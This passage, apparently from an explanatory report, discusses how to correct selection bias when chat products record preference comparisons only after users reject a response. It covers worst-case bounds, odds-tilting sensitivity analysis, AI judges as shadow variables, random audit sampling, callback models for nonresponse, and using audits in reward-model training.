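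Dominitz and Manski recommend reporting the midpoint of the bounds because it minimizes the largest possible error. In the chat example, the midpoint is 54%, which could be wrong by up to 45 points, while the recorded 90% could be wrong by up to 81. The midpoint is close to 50% because the log contains so little information, so it is not evidence that the second response is slightly better.

Such wide bounds are useful in practice because they show how much of any narrower estimate comes from its assumptions, but some statisticians consider them useless. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, recounts that William Cochran helped propose a worst-case analysis of surveys in 1954 but later dismissed the resulting errors as too large to be useful. Manski argues that researchers should acknowledge what their data cannot show, and he calls the routine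 assumption that data are missing at random a case of "incredible certitude".

If each response sometimes comes first and sometimes second, a developer can narrow the bounds. In the earlier example with normally distributed tastes, the developer can infer from the turns that begin with A that between 5% and 89% of users prefer A. The turns that begin with B give a range of 47% to 97%. If the order is random and doesn't affect which response users prefer, both ranges must contain the true share, so it lies between 47% and 89%. The true share in the example is 76%. Manski calls this an intersection bound, and it uses the order of the responses as an instrument.

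Bounds also narrow if some comparisons are missing for reasons unrelated to taste. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) applies this idea to a study of HIV in Malawi, where some test results were missing because of careless data collection or because people had moved. Suppose 40% of chat turns came from a version of the app with no "regenerate" button, which the developer had given to random users. Leaving those turns out raises the rejection rate to 17% and narrows the bounds only slightly, to 15% and 98%.

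### Assuming that satisfied users like the first response more

A natural assumption is that accepting users prefer the second response no more often than rejecting users do. Then x is at most 0.9, so the target rate is at most 90%, which is the recorded rate. The assumption leaves the lower bound at 9%, so the developer still can't tell which response most users prefer.

This resembles the monotone assumptions in *Monotone Instrumental Variables with an Application to the Returns to Schooling* (Manski and Pepper, 1998). Manski and Pepper assume only that one group's average outcome is at least as high as another's, not that the two are equal. In their study of schooling and wages, one such assumption did little by itself to narrow the bounds, but combining it with two others made them fairly tight.

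If users share an acceptance threshold and their tastes for the two responses are independent, it is safe to assume that users who reject the first response are at least as likely to prefer the second as users who stay silent. Users who reject the first response like it less, and the less a user likes it, the more likely that user is to prefer the second. If tastes are normally distributed, the assumption also holds when tastes for the two responses are positively correlated, as long as they vary equally across users for both responses.

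The assumption can fail if the second response has more of whatever caused the rejection. Suppose the first response contains one joke and the second contains five. The 10% of users who dislike jokes reject the first, and only 20% of them prefer the second. Of the other 90%, 60% prefer the second. The target rate is then 56%, but the assumption implies a rate of 20% or less. The assumption could also fail on an entertainment app such as Chai's, where some users may retry a reply they enjoyed to see what else the chatbot might write.

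If the assumption is wrong, how far off the ceiling can be depends on the recorded rate. If the second response wins 90% of comparisons, the ceiling can be at most 9 points too low, because the target rate can't exceed 99%. In the joke example, it is 36 points too low. The assumption is therefore riskiest when the second response loses most of the comparisons.

Even those 9 points can change a decision. Manski recommends considering the minimax-regret rule, which means choosing the option whose worst possible shortfall is smallest. Suppose a developer must adopt the style of one response, and measures the shortfall as the majority by which users would have preferred the other. If the target rate could be anywhere from 9% to 99%, adopting the first style risks a shortfall of 98 points and adopting the second risks 82, so a developer following the rule adopts the second. Lowering the ceiling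 to 90% cuts the first style's risk to 80 points and reverses the choice, so the data give little support for either style.

### Tilting the odds

Sensitivity analysis gives estimates between these bounds. The developer assumes that accepting users have lower odds of preferring the second response than rejecting users do, and varies how much lower. In the example, rejecting users prefer the second response with odds of 9 to 1. The table shows results for those odds divided by successive powers of e (about 2.7).

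| Odds divided by | Accepting users who prefer the second | All users who prefer the second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| e (2.7) | 77% | 78% |
| e² (7.4) | 55% | 58% |
| e³ (20.1) | 31% | 37% |

The target rate falls below 50% when the divisor exceeds about 11. By Bayes' rule, a divisor of 11 means that users who would prefer the second response have 11 times the odds of rejecting the first as other users. A developer who considers so strong a link implausible can conclude that most users prefer the second response.

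A large divisor is not implausible if tastes persist. Under the normal model from the previous section, a 10% rejection rate and a 90% recorded rate imply a divisor of about 18 and a target rate of 39% if tastes persist fully. If half the variance in taste persists, the divisor is about 4 and the target rate is 72%.

A developer can calculate the average divisor when the same model writes both responses with the same settings. The order of the responses is then random, so across all turns users would prefer the second response half the time, apart from any effect of reading order. A recorded rate of 90% then implies the divisor of 11. The developer could apply that figure to a product in which a different model writes the regenerations, but only as a rough guide, because the divisor partly reflects how often the first model writes a poor response, which may differ between products.

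Researchers in other fields often consider much smaller divisors. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, reanalyzed loan data from a German bank, which could observe repayment only for applicants it had accepted. In a model of repayment among existing customers, nine coefficients were statistically significant. Bücker then allowed for the possibility that good applicants were up to 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as bad ones with identical records. Once sampling error was included, only one of the nine, the coefficient for the lowest credit-bureau class, still had a clear sign.

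Tilting the odds is a simple pattern-mixture model. Such a model describes preferences separately for each pattern of missing data, here rejected and accepted turns, and then averages them. Heckman's model instead starts from the preferences of all users. *Identification and Doubly Robust Estimation of Data Missing Not at Random* (2015) describes how the statistician Roderick Little made pattern-mixture models usable by setting the unknown part equal to a known function of the observed part. Dividing the odds by a chosen number is one such function, and dividing by 1 is the same as assuming that the data are missing at random.

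Pattern-mixture models make the crucial assumption easy to see, whereas in Heckman's model much of it is contained in the assumed shape of the distribution. But a pattern-mixture model can't estimate the divisor, because every value fits the log equally well. Allowing any divisor of 1 or more returns the range to 9% to 90%, and allowing smaller divisors as well raises the upper limit back to 99%.

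To use this in training, a developer could generate a second response for each accepted turn and label it with a tilted probability of being preferred. If a model fitted to the rejected turns predicts log-odds of Δ for the second response, the label is σ(Δ − log divisor). Training one reward model for each plausible divisor would show which rankings hold for all of them and which change, meaning the comparisons can't settle them.

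### How a shadow variable works

A shadow variable is a measurement available on every turn that helps to predict the user's preference. Among users with the same preference and the same recorded features, it must also be unrelated to whether they reject. This second requirement is called the exclusion condition, and an instrument has a different one:

- shadow variable: unrelated to rejection, given the preference and the recorded features
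- instrument: unrelated to the preference, given the recorded features.

The terms are easy to confuse because some researchers call a shadow variable a "nonresponse instrument", as *Nonparametric Estimation of Path-specific Effects in Presence of Nonignorable Missing Covariates* (2024) notes.

*Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) describes a standard example, a study of children's mental health in Connecticut. Researchers wanted teachers' assessments of the children, but some were missing. Parents' reports could serve as a shadow variable because parents and teachers tend to agree. The exclusion condition holds if, among teachers with the same opinion, the parent's opinion does not affect whether the teacher responds.

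For chat data, the measurement could be the verdict of an AI judge, a language model that compares the two responses. Suppose that in the recorded comparisons, the judge picks the second response 70% of the time when the user preferred it and 40% of the time when the user preferred the first. On accepted turns, for which the developer has generated second responses, the judge picks the second 52% of the time. If the exclusion condition holds, the rates of 70% and 40% apply to accepting users too, so

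0.52 = 0.70x + 0.40(1 − x).

This gives x = 40% and a target rate of 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.4, or 45%. The judge is often wrong, but its errors don't bias the estimate as long as they are equally frequent on rejected and accepted turns. *On Varieties of Doubly Robust Estimators Under Missingness Not at Random* (2015) confirms that a binary shadow variable is enough when the outcome is also binary.

The estimate is less precise than it looks. From 10,000 turns the developer gets 1,000 comparisons, and in only 100 of them does the user prefer the first response. The judge's 40% rate is calculated from those 100, and the 95% margin of error on the target rate is about 18 points. With 100,000 turns it is about 6 points. In the business plan example, everyone who rejects the frank critique prefers the other answer, so there are no comparisons from which to calculate the judge's rate, and the method can't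 be used.

A judge that rarely agrees with users makes the estimate even worse. Bücker simulated shadow variables of different strengths and tried to estimate how strongly the outcome affected response. With 8,000 records, a valid 95% confidence set had both an upper and a lower limit in 88.5% of runs when the correlation between the shadow variable and the unexplained part of the outcome was 0.5, but in only 6.8% when it was 0.05. The usual kind of confidence interval always has two limits, but at the lower correlation it contained the true value only 90.5% of the time.

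### Language models as weak shadow variables

Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, develop a version for ratings, such as the one to five stars that some customers leave after talking to customer service. A yes-or-no measurement isn't enough to determine the shares of all five ratings, but it can still narrow the worst-case bounds if it meets the exclusion condition. They call any measurement that meets this condition a weak shadow variable, however little it reveals about the rating.

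Their method relies on linear programs, which find the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. For each rating y, let α(y) be the share of all customers who would give that rating and do respond. Let w(y) be the unknown number of silent customers with that rating for each one who responds. The average rating is then

Σ y × α(y) × (1 + w(y)).

The first program finds the lowest possible average and the second finds the highest. Without a measurement, the only constraints are that no w(y) is negative and that the shares add up to 1. The average is then lowest if every silent customer would have given one star and highest if they all would have given five, as in Manski's bounds.

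Each value f of the measurement adds a constraint:

Σ α(f, y) × w(y) = β(f).

Here α(f, y) is the share of all customers who respond with rating y and have measurement f, and β(f) is the share who stay silent and have measurement f. Both come from the data. The exclusion condition allows w to depend on y alone. If there are enough independent constraints, only one set of w values satisfies them, and the two averages are equal. In the AI judge example, two verdicts and two preferences give two equations with two unknowns, so both bounds equal 45%. If users could also answer "the same", as in ChatGPT's question, there would be three unknowns, and a two-way verdict would leave a range.

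Chen and colleagues tested the method on 3,300 customer-service conversations from JD.com, a large Chinese online retailer. Annotators had rated every conversation from 1 to 5, so the true average was known. To simulate silence, the researchers had a language model role-play a person drawn at random from 2,000 written personas, read the conversation, and estimate how likely that person would be to leave a rating. They then used these probabilities to hide some of the ratings.

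For the measurements, the researchers used other prompts to ask a model to take the view of that same persona, a typical customer or a service auditor, and to judge the overall quality, the handling of the request, or whether the customer's problem was solved. They tried each of the 12 prompts with three language models.

Without a measurement, the bounds on the average rating were 2.05 points apart, which implies that just over half of the ratings were missing. With a measurement, they averaged 0.23 points apart, which is 89% narrower. The midpoint of the narrower bounds was off by 0.06 points on average, about 41% less than established methods. Yes-or-no questions about whether the problem was solved gave the narrowest bounds, 0.16 points apart. Prompts that used the persona tended to predict ratings better but were also more closely linked to who responded, which weakens the exclusion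 condition.

These results probably overstate what the method would achieve with real customers, because the annotators and the language models read the same transcripts and a language model also decided who would respond. Heckman's method was at a disadvantage because it had no instrument, since the same measurement predicted both the rating and the response. The midpoint may also be inaccurate, because the true average can lie anywhere within the bounds. In a separate simulation by the same researchers, the bounds were 3.893 and 4.132, and the true average was 3.900.

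The researchers also checked the exclusion condition. Among conversations with the same rating, the chance of a response differed by less than 4.5 percentage points between values of the measurement. When about half of customers respond, a 4.5-point gap changes the odds of a response by roughly a fifth. Rejections are rarer, so the same gap would change their odds more. An increase from 8% to 12.5%, for example, raises the odds by about two thirds.

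### Applying the method to comparisons

Before a judge can assess accepted turns, the developer has to generate their missing second responses. A random sample of accepted turns would be enough, because the method needs only the judge's average verdict on them.

The judge must then work in the same way on accepted and rejected turns. Its input should include the two responses in random order and the conversation only up to the first response, with no indication of whether the user rejected that turn. A "thanks" after an accepted answer would give the judge evidence that rejected turns never contain.

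A judge given only the prompt and the two responses cannot distinguish between users. In the mortgage example, it would give the same verdict for the user who hates lists as for the one who likes them. Its verdicts are therefore informative only when averaged over many different pairs. Chen and colleagues had an easier task because their transcripts included the customers' own words, such as complaints about slow service. A developer could also give the judge a user's earlier messages, but those may reveal how readily that user rejects responses.

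### When an AI judge breaks the exclusion condition

The exclusion condition is harder to meet for comparisons than for ratings. A rating records how satisfied a customer was, which may be much of the reason for responding, whereas a preference records only which of two responses the user liked better. Two users may both prefer the second response, one because the first was poor and the other because the first was good but the second was excellent. The user who found the first response poor is much more likely to reject it, and an AI judge is probably also more likely to pick the second response in that case, because it detects the same flaws.

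Suppose users reject first responses with visible flaws, such as stopping mid-sentence, and the judge marks them down for the same flaws. The judge's rates of 70% and 40% then come from turns where such flaws are common. On accepted turns, where they are less common, the judge might pick the second response only 60% of the time when the user would prefer it and 30% of the time when the user wouldn't. Its average of 52% on those turns would then mean that 73% of accepting users prefer the second response. The true target rate would be 75%, but the method would still estimate 45%. The correction would therefore make the second response look too bad, whereas selection alone usually makes it look too good.

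Bücker proves a related result for lenders who accept applicants according to a score designed to predict repayment. Any characteristic that improves the score's predictions violates the exclusion condition. In the German bank's data, the credit bureau score was the only characteristic that predicted repayment well enough to be useful, and it was also one of the strongest predictors of acceptance. An earlier analysis had used the number of months at the current address, which was almost unrelated to acceptance but hardly predicted repayment either. Like lenders, users decide based on what they can see, so any visible flaw that affects their preferences is likely to affect their rejections as well.

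A reward model trained on post-rejection comparisons would be an especially poor judge, because its scores can mostly reflect rejection rates. If they do, the scores would correlate with rejection even among users with the same preference.

A developer can reduce the problem by recording visible flaws, such as missing text or the wrong language, and applying the method separately to responses with and without them. Asking the judge narrow factual questions, such as whether a calculation is correct, may also help, as it did in the customer-service test. But a verdict on correctness reveals little about whether users prefer lists or paragraphs, and the estimate becomes less precise as the verdicts become less relevant to the preference being measured.

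Chen and colleagues provide a sensitivity analysis for the violations that remain. It allows the odds of staying silent to vary with the measurement, up to a chosen factor above or below their average for people with the same outcome. Applied to the AI judge, it gives these bounds on the target rate:

| Largest factor allowed | Target preference rate |
|---|---|
| 1 (the condition holds exactly) | 45% |
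| 1.1 | 34% to 55% |
| 1.2 | 22% to 64% |
| 1.5 | 9% to 89% |

Even a factor of 1.1 makes it uncertain which response most users prefer, and a factor of 1.5 gives a range nearly as wide as the worst case.

The data can sometimes show that the condition has failed. If the judge picked the second response on only 35% of accepted turns, below both 40% and 70%, no value of x between 0 and 1 would fit. Finding a value that fits does not show that the condition holds, because some value of x gives the example's 52% whether the judge's rates on accepted turns are 70% and 40% or 60% and 30%. To find out which rates are right, the developer would have to ask some satisfied users for a comparison.

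## How can the data be collected so that the bias can be measured?

A developer can measure the bias by also asking a random sample of satisfied users to compare two responses. In the example where 10% of users reject the first response and 90% of those prefer the second, the log alone is consistent with anywhere from 9% to 99% of all users preferring the second. A thousand comparisons from satisfied users narrow that range to a few percentage points. The main difficulty is that many users ignore such requests, and those who answer may have different preferences from those who don't.

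### Two-phase sampling

Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed the method in 1946 for mail surveys. Mailing a questionnaire to everyone is cheap, but many people don't reply. Interviewers then visit a random sample of those who didn't, which costs far more per person but covers the group missing from the mail responses. *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs* (Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel, 2018) adapts the method to the US Economic Census, and *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys* (Mather, Boulet and Brennan, 2024) describes two rounds of the Canadian Social Survey that limited telephone follow-up to a random subsample.

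In a chat product, the first phase consists of the post-rejection comparisons, which are easy to collect. In the second phase, the developer draws a random sample of accepted turns, called an audit sample, and asks those users to compare two responses as well. Their answers provide an estimate of the share of accepting users who prefer the second response, which is the only number missing from the log.

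If 1,000 audited users answer and 40% of them prefer the second response, the target rate is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4, or 45%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the audit. Its standard error is 0.9 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 1,000), or 1.4 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 42% to 48% and most users prefer the first response. The audit also measures the divisor, which had to be assumed in the sensitivity analysis. The odds of preferring the second response are 9 to 1 among rejecting users and 2 to 3 among accepting users, so the divisor is 9 / (2/3), or 13.5.

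The log adds little to the precision of this estimate because rejected turns make up only a tenth of all turns. An estimate from 10,000 post-rejection comparisons and 1,000 audited ones is about as precise as one from 1,270 comparisons in a random sample of all turns. The 10,000 post-rejection comparisons therefore add about as much information as 270 random ones.

An audit can also be too small to help. Thompson and colleagues warn that the extra sampling variance can cancel out the reduction in bias. If the log's estimate were off by only 3 points, an audit of fewer than about 200 answers would typically be off by more. But the developer can't know in advance that the log is so close, and here it is off by 45 points.

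### Why a small audit can be worth more than a large log

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives an exact formula for the error of an average taken over whatever records happen to exist:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ.

Here f is the share of the population with a record, σ is the standard deviation of the answers, and ρ is the correlation, across the population, between having a record and the answer. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds however the records were collected. Random sampling works because it keeps ρ close to zero.

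Suppose a product has 10 million turns and records comparisons on 2% of them. Half of all users would prefer the second response, and ρ is 0.05. Even this small correlation means that the product records comparisons on 2.7% of turns from users who prefer the second response and 1.3% of turns from other users. The error is 0.05 × 7 × 0.5, or 17.5 points, so the recorded share preferring the second response is 67.5% rather than the true 50%. This error from 200,000 comparisons is about the same size as the typical error from a random sample of eight.

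The usual margin of error doesn't reveal the bias, since it is only 0.2 points for 200,000 comparisons. More traffic makes the margin more misleading because, if f and ρ stay the same, it shrinks while the error stays at 17.5 points. Meng calls this the "Big Data Paradox". In the example with a 10% rejection rate, ρ is about 0.3, and the post-rejection log is only slightly more informative than a single random comparison, however many comparisons it contains.

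Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election, where the correlation for reporting a vote for Donald Trump was about −0.005. At that level, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, estimate Trump's support about as accurately as a random sample of 400. According to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, a vaccination survey in India with a median of 25,000 respondents was off by 37% on average, and a designed survey of 2,700 by 14%. The smaller survey did better but was still far from accurate, so a small sample does not guarantee a good estimate.

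A developer cannot estimate ρ from the recorded answers alone, because they include only people who have a record. Meng could calculate it only after the election revealed the true result. For a chat product, the audit serves the same purpose. Meng also suggests using correlations from past elections as a rough guide to future ones, and a developer could do the same between audits. But rejection rates and the reasons behind them change as models improve, so the developer would still need new audits.

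### When users ignore the request

The audit solves the problem only if the users it selects reply. Suppose the developer asks 1,000 users who accepted the first response, 400 of whom prefer the second, and repeats the request to those who ignore it. Users who prefer the second response are more willing to answer.

| | Prefer the second | Prefer the first | Share who prefer the second |
|---|---|---|---|
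| Answer the first request | 200 | 120 | 63% |
| Answer the second request | 100 | 96 | 51% |
| Never answer | 100 | 384 | 21% |
| All | 400 | 600 | 40% |

Among the 516 users who answer, 58% prefer the second response, which would put the target rate at 61% instead of 45%. With no assumption about the 484 who don't answer, the target rate could be anywhere from 36% to 80%. This range is still half as wide as the one without an audit.

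The fall from 63% to 51% suggests that silent users like the second response even less. Treating late responders as stand-ins for people who never respond, a common shortcut, only lowers the audited rate from 58% to 55%. A callback model makes better use of the same information by assuming that a user's preference changes the odds of answering by the same factor at both requests. In the table, the two factors are equal only if 100 of the 484 silent users prefer the second response and 384 do not. Preferring the second response then multiplies the odds of answering by 4 each time, and the model recovers the correct 40%.

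*Correction for nonignorable nonresponse bias in the estimation of turnout using callback data* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a mail survey about the 2020 US election, in which official turnout was 66.4%. Of the 3,892 people in the analysis, 1,312 answered the first invitation, 495 answered the second and 2,085 never replied.

| Method | Estimated turnout | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
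| Respondents only | 85.8% | 83.8% to 87.7% |
| Weighting, assuming missing at random | 80.9% | 78.3% to 83.5% |
| Late responders as stand-ins | 83.8% | 82.8% to 84.9% |
| Callback model | 66.6% | 52.3% to 80.8% |

The callback model's estimate is within 0.2 points of the correct value, but its interval is 28 points wide, so the close agreement is partly luck. Li and colleagues also relied on people's own reports of whether they voted. Some respondents in such surveys claim to have voted when they didn't, so the model may have attributed some of that exaggeration to nonresponse.

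Callback models can also be used to test whether answers are missing at random, which can't be tested from the log of rejections. *Using level-of-effort paradata in non-response adjustments with application to field surveys* (2013) proposes such a test for surveys that record their contact attempts. In the turnout study, voters' odds of responding were an estimated 4.4 times those of nonvoters, and the interval excluded equal odds. This evidence depends on the assumption that the factor stays constant. In a chat product, a second request might annoy people who didn't mind the first, or arrive after they have forgotten the conversation.

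Interviewers for the 2018 Consumer Expenditure Survey made up to about 30 attempts to reach someone, according to *A stableness of resistance model for nonresponse adjustment with callback data* (2021). A chat product could hardly ask a user about one response that many times. It could offer an incentive, such as extra usage, but some users would then click anything to collect it. Incentives may not help much either. In the turnout survey, making a cash payment visible through the envelope had no discernible effect on responses. A developer who tries an incentive could offer it to a random half of the audited users to see whether it changes who answers as well as how many do.

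Paid raters answer nearly every request, but they did not ask the original question and may have different tastes. A developer can measure the difference by having them judge the audited pairs too. Suppose raters pick the second response in 55% of 20,000 accepted turns. On the 1,000 turns where a user also answered, raters pick it 54% of the time and users 40%. Subtracting the 14-point gap from 55% gives 41%. This estimate is more precise than one from the users' answers alone only if raters' and users' choices on individual pairs have a correlation above about 0.5. The method assumes that the gap is the same for users who ignored the request.

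Simulated users are a weaker substitute. Tigre and Souto cite work by Peng and coauthors (2025) on "digital twins", which are language models given at least 500 of a person's earlier answers. The twins' answers had a correlation of only 0.20 with those of the people they imitated. Newer models may do better, but a developer would need real answers from the same kind of users to find out.

### Randomizing the request and recording it

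The developer's software should use only information in the log and a random number to select which turns to audit, rather than leaving the choice to users. The developer can then record the exact probability that each turn is audited instead of estimating it. These probabilities can differ as long as none is zero. For example, a developer might request feedback on 1 in 100 medical questions and 1 in 1,000 recipe requests, then weight each answer by the inverse of its audit probability.

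Some products already do part of this. Anthropic documents a setting for its coding tool, Claude Code, that fixes the probability of showing a satisfaction survey at any value from 0 to 1. The survey asks about the session and doesn't compare responses. Users who disable telemetry have a probability of zero because the survey stays off for them. Google says that users of AI Studio, its tool for developers, may occasionally see two responses side by side and be asked to pick one.

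The timing of the request determines which users it reaches. Waiting until the user sends another message confirms that they accepted the response, but misses everyone who closes the window. Showing two responses straight away on random turns reaches all users, including those who would have closed the window or pressed "regenerate". Those comparisons are enough to estimate the target rate without the rejection log.

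Running both versions shows whether rejecting a response changes how users judge it, which neither version can show alone. Suppose random side-by-side requests give 43% for the second response and audits of accepting users give 40%. Then the users who would have rejected the first response must prefer the second 70% of the time, since (0.43 − 0.9 × 0.4) / 0.1 = 0.7. After an actual rejection, they prefer it 90% of the time. The act of rejecting would account for the 20-point difference, and the true target rate would be 43%. This calculation needs a lot of data because dividing by 0.1 multiplies the errors by ten. With 10,000 answers to each kind of request, the 70% has a standard error of nearly 7 points.

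Tigre and Souto stress that correcting for nonresponse requires a record of everyone invited, including those who never answered. For each request, the log should therefore hold:

- the probability of asking and whether the request appeared on screen
- both responses, their order, and the model version and settings behind each
- the answer, or the fact that the user dismissed or ignored the question
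- the number of earlier requests and the time taken to answer.

The product should record why each response was regenerated. It can automatically detect regenerations caused by server errors or interrupted responses and exclude them from the preference data. For the rest, it could offer users a few reasons to select with one tap, such as a factual mistake, the wrong style, or wanting another version. Many users will skip the question, but even partial answers would show whether, as the model improves, users reject responses less often for faults and more often as a matter of taste.

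A developer can also choose which responses to show. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) proposes sometimes drawing one response from a version of the model that leans toward high-reward answers and the other from a version that leans away from them. In tests with repeated rounds of DPO, this reduced the labeling and computation needed by over 40%, although a reward model replaced human judges. Such pairs are useful for training, but they don't measure how often users would prefer an ordinary regeneration, so an audit also needs pairs from the model that would actually have answered.

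### Combining logs with a small experiment

Since audits are expensive, a developer will also want to use the much larger log. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) reports the closest test so far, though it studies a different selection problem, in which users choose their language model. Someone who likes short summaries picks a terse model and then rates it highly, so the model's average rating in the log is too high.

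Jin and Syrgkanis combine three sources: a large log, a small experiment that assigns models at random, and a simulator that reruns any model on a stored prompt. They prove that the experiment and the simulator are enough to determine how well each model would do across all users, because the simulator supplies the outputs and the experiment supplies unbiased scores for them. Adding the log can make the estimate more precise. In a chat product, the simulator corresponds to generating the missing second responses, and the experiment corresponds to the audit.

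The researchers compared six ways of predicting scores, using 48 news articles and 20 systems that summarized them. A language model had graded every summary, and they resampled those grades to create artificial logs and experiments. They measured regret, which is how much worse the recommended system was than the best one for each article. The table shows averages over 48 settings. Excess regret is measured relative to the best method in each setting.

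| Method | Use of the log | Use of the experiment | Average rank | Excess regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVCI | Pooled with the experiment | Pooled with the log; also sets the log's weight | 2.04 | 4.8% |
| OBS-Only | Supplies all the scores | None | 2.83 | 7.9% |
| EXP-Only | None | Supplies all the scores | 2.90 | 8.8% |
| Grounded | First prediction | Corrects that prediction | 3.21 | 7.9% |
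| CVCI-Residual | First prediction, and part of the correction | The rest of the correction | 4.40 | 24.0% |
| Representation-EXP | Compact description of each summary | Scores based on that description | 5.62 | 77.6% |

Pooling did best overall, but the experiment alone did slightly better when it was large enough. Under the simpler of two scoring rules, with 20 experimental scores, CVCI's regret was 0.0128 with 2,000 log entries and 0.0120 with 20,000, compared with 0.0170 and 0.0140 for the experiment alone. With 200 experimental scores, the experiment alone had slightly lower regret than CVCI, at 0.0121 compared with 0.0128 for 2,000 log entries and 0.0118 compared with 0.0120 for 20,000.

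These last two gaps are smaller than the variation in EXP-Only's own regret. With 20 scores, that regret differed by 0.0030 between the two log sizes, even though EXP-Only ignores the log. Other comparisons give conflicting results on when the log helps. In a simulation with 20,000 log entries, the experiment alone did better at five of six strengths of self-selection with 100 scores and at none with 20. In a separate comparison on the real summaries, it did better at four of six with 20 scores and at none with 100.

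In a second benchmark, on software patches, Representation-EXP did best when the score depended mostly on qualities such as the patch's size, because the log's description of each patch captured those qualities. Methods that used the log's scores did better when the score depended mostly on whether the patch fixed the bug. A log is therefore useful to the extent that it describes what users care about, which a developer can't judge from the log's size.

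Post-rejection logs would probably be harder to use than the logs Jin and Syrgkanis consider. They assume that the same person would give the same output the same score in the log and in the experiment. That assumption fails if rejecting a response changes a user's judgment. Their method also covers only single exchanges without follow-up. They recommend confirming any real decision with a live randomized test.

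### Interruption, careless answers and privacy

Measuring a single preference rate requires few interruptions. If half of users answer, 1,000 comparisons take 2,000 requests. Spread over one day in a product with a million daily turns, that is one turn in 500, so someone who sends 50 prompts a day would see a request about every ten days. Training a reward model on audited comparisons would take many more. Even rare requests irritate some people. *Disable “How is Claude doing this session” feedback prompts in Claude Code* explains how to turn off a survey that interrupts work. People who turn it off drop out of every later audit, so asking too often also damages the sample.

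Users give less useful answers when a feedback request is poorly designed. In *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, an OpenAI forum user complains that ChatGPT's side-by-side view cuts off text on an iPad, so the reader has to scroll back and forth in both responses. The complaint about forced choices in *Stupid Feature* suggests adding "the same" and "neither" as options.

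Careless answers pull results toward 50%. If a fifth of audited users pick at random, a true rate of 40% appears as 42%, and the estimated target rate rises from 45% to 47%. The developer can estimate the share of careless users by repeating some comparisons with the order reversed. If careful users always choose the same response both times and careless users do so half the time, 90% agreement implies that 20% of users are careless. Careful users also change their minds sometimes, so this estimate is an upper limit.

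Privacy concerns affect who answers. *Assume that “How is Claude doing this session?” is a privacy loophole* gives a first-hand account of paying extra for a business account with OpenAI and never pressing the thumbs buttons, because OpenAI's terms allow it to train on the whole conversation attached to any feedback. People with confidential work or medical questions have the most reason to withhold feedback, which would leave their preferences out of the audit. A developer could reduce this problem by promising to use audit answers only for measurement and by storing the choice without the conversation, although choices stored without their text can't be used to train a reward model.

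### Using the audit in training

One option is to add the audited comparisons to the training data with weights. If users reject 10,000 of a product's 100,000 turns and the developer audits 1,000 of the other 90,000, each audited comparison gets a weight of 90. Each post-rejection comparison gets a weight of 1. This works even if persistent tastes drive the rejections, because the audit gives every accepted turn a known chance of selection. However, the 11,000 comparisons have an effective sample size of only about 1,230, and a large reward model could easily memorize the 1,000 audited comparisons, which carry 90% of the weight.

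A correction term requires less audit data. The developer trains a reward model on the full log, then uses the audited comparisons to fit a small adjustment based on a few features, such as length, format, bluntness and whether the response is a refusal. In the business plan example, the log makes the frank critique look worse than the noncommittal answer, and an adjustment for bluntness could reverse that ranking. The adjustment can't fix errors that its features don't capture.

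The doubly robust loss offers a more general correction, since the audit supplies exact propensities. However, the noise it adds can outweigh the bias it removes. When Jin and Syrgkanis estimated each system's average score, using 800 experimental scores for this kind of correction cut the log-only method's error from 0.048 to 0.031. The same correction raised the experiment-only method's error from 0.060 to 0.080, because that method had little bias to remove.

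The developer can also use the audit as a held-out test by keeping the audited comparisons out of training and checking how often the reward model predicts them correctly. With 1,000 comparisons and an accuracy near 70%, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points. The developer can use the same test to compare a plain reward model with ones that use weights, a Heckman correction or tilted labels, and can check refusals or blunt answers separately if the audit includes enough of them. A developer who also wants to train on the audit should split it by user, so that one person's tastes don't appear in both the training and test sets. With only 1,000 comparisons, it's probably better to use them all for testing, because that is enough to expose a badly biased reward model but too few to contribute much to training a new one.
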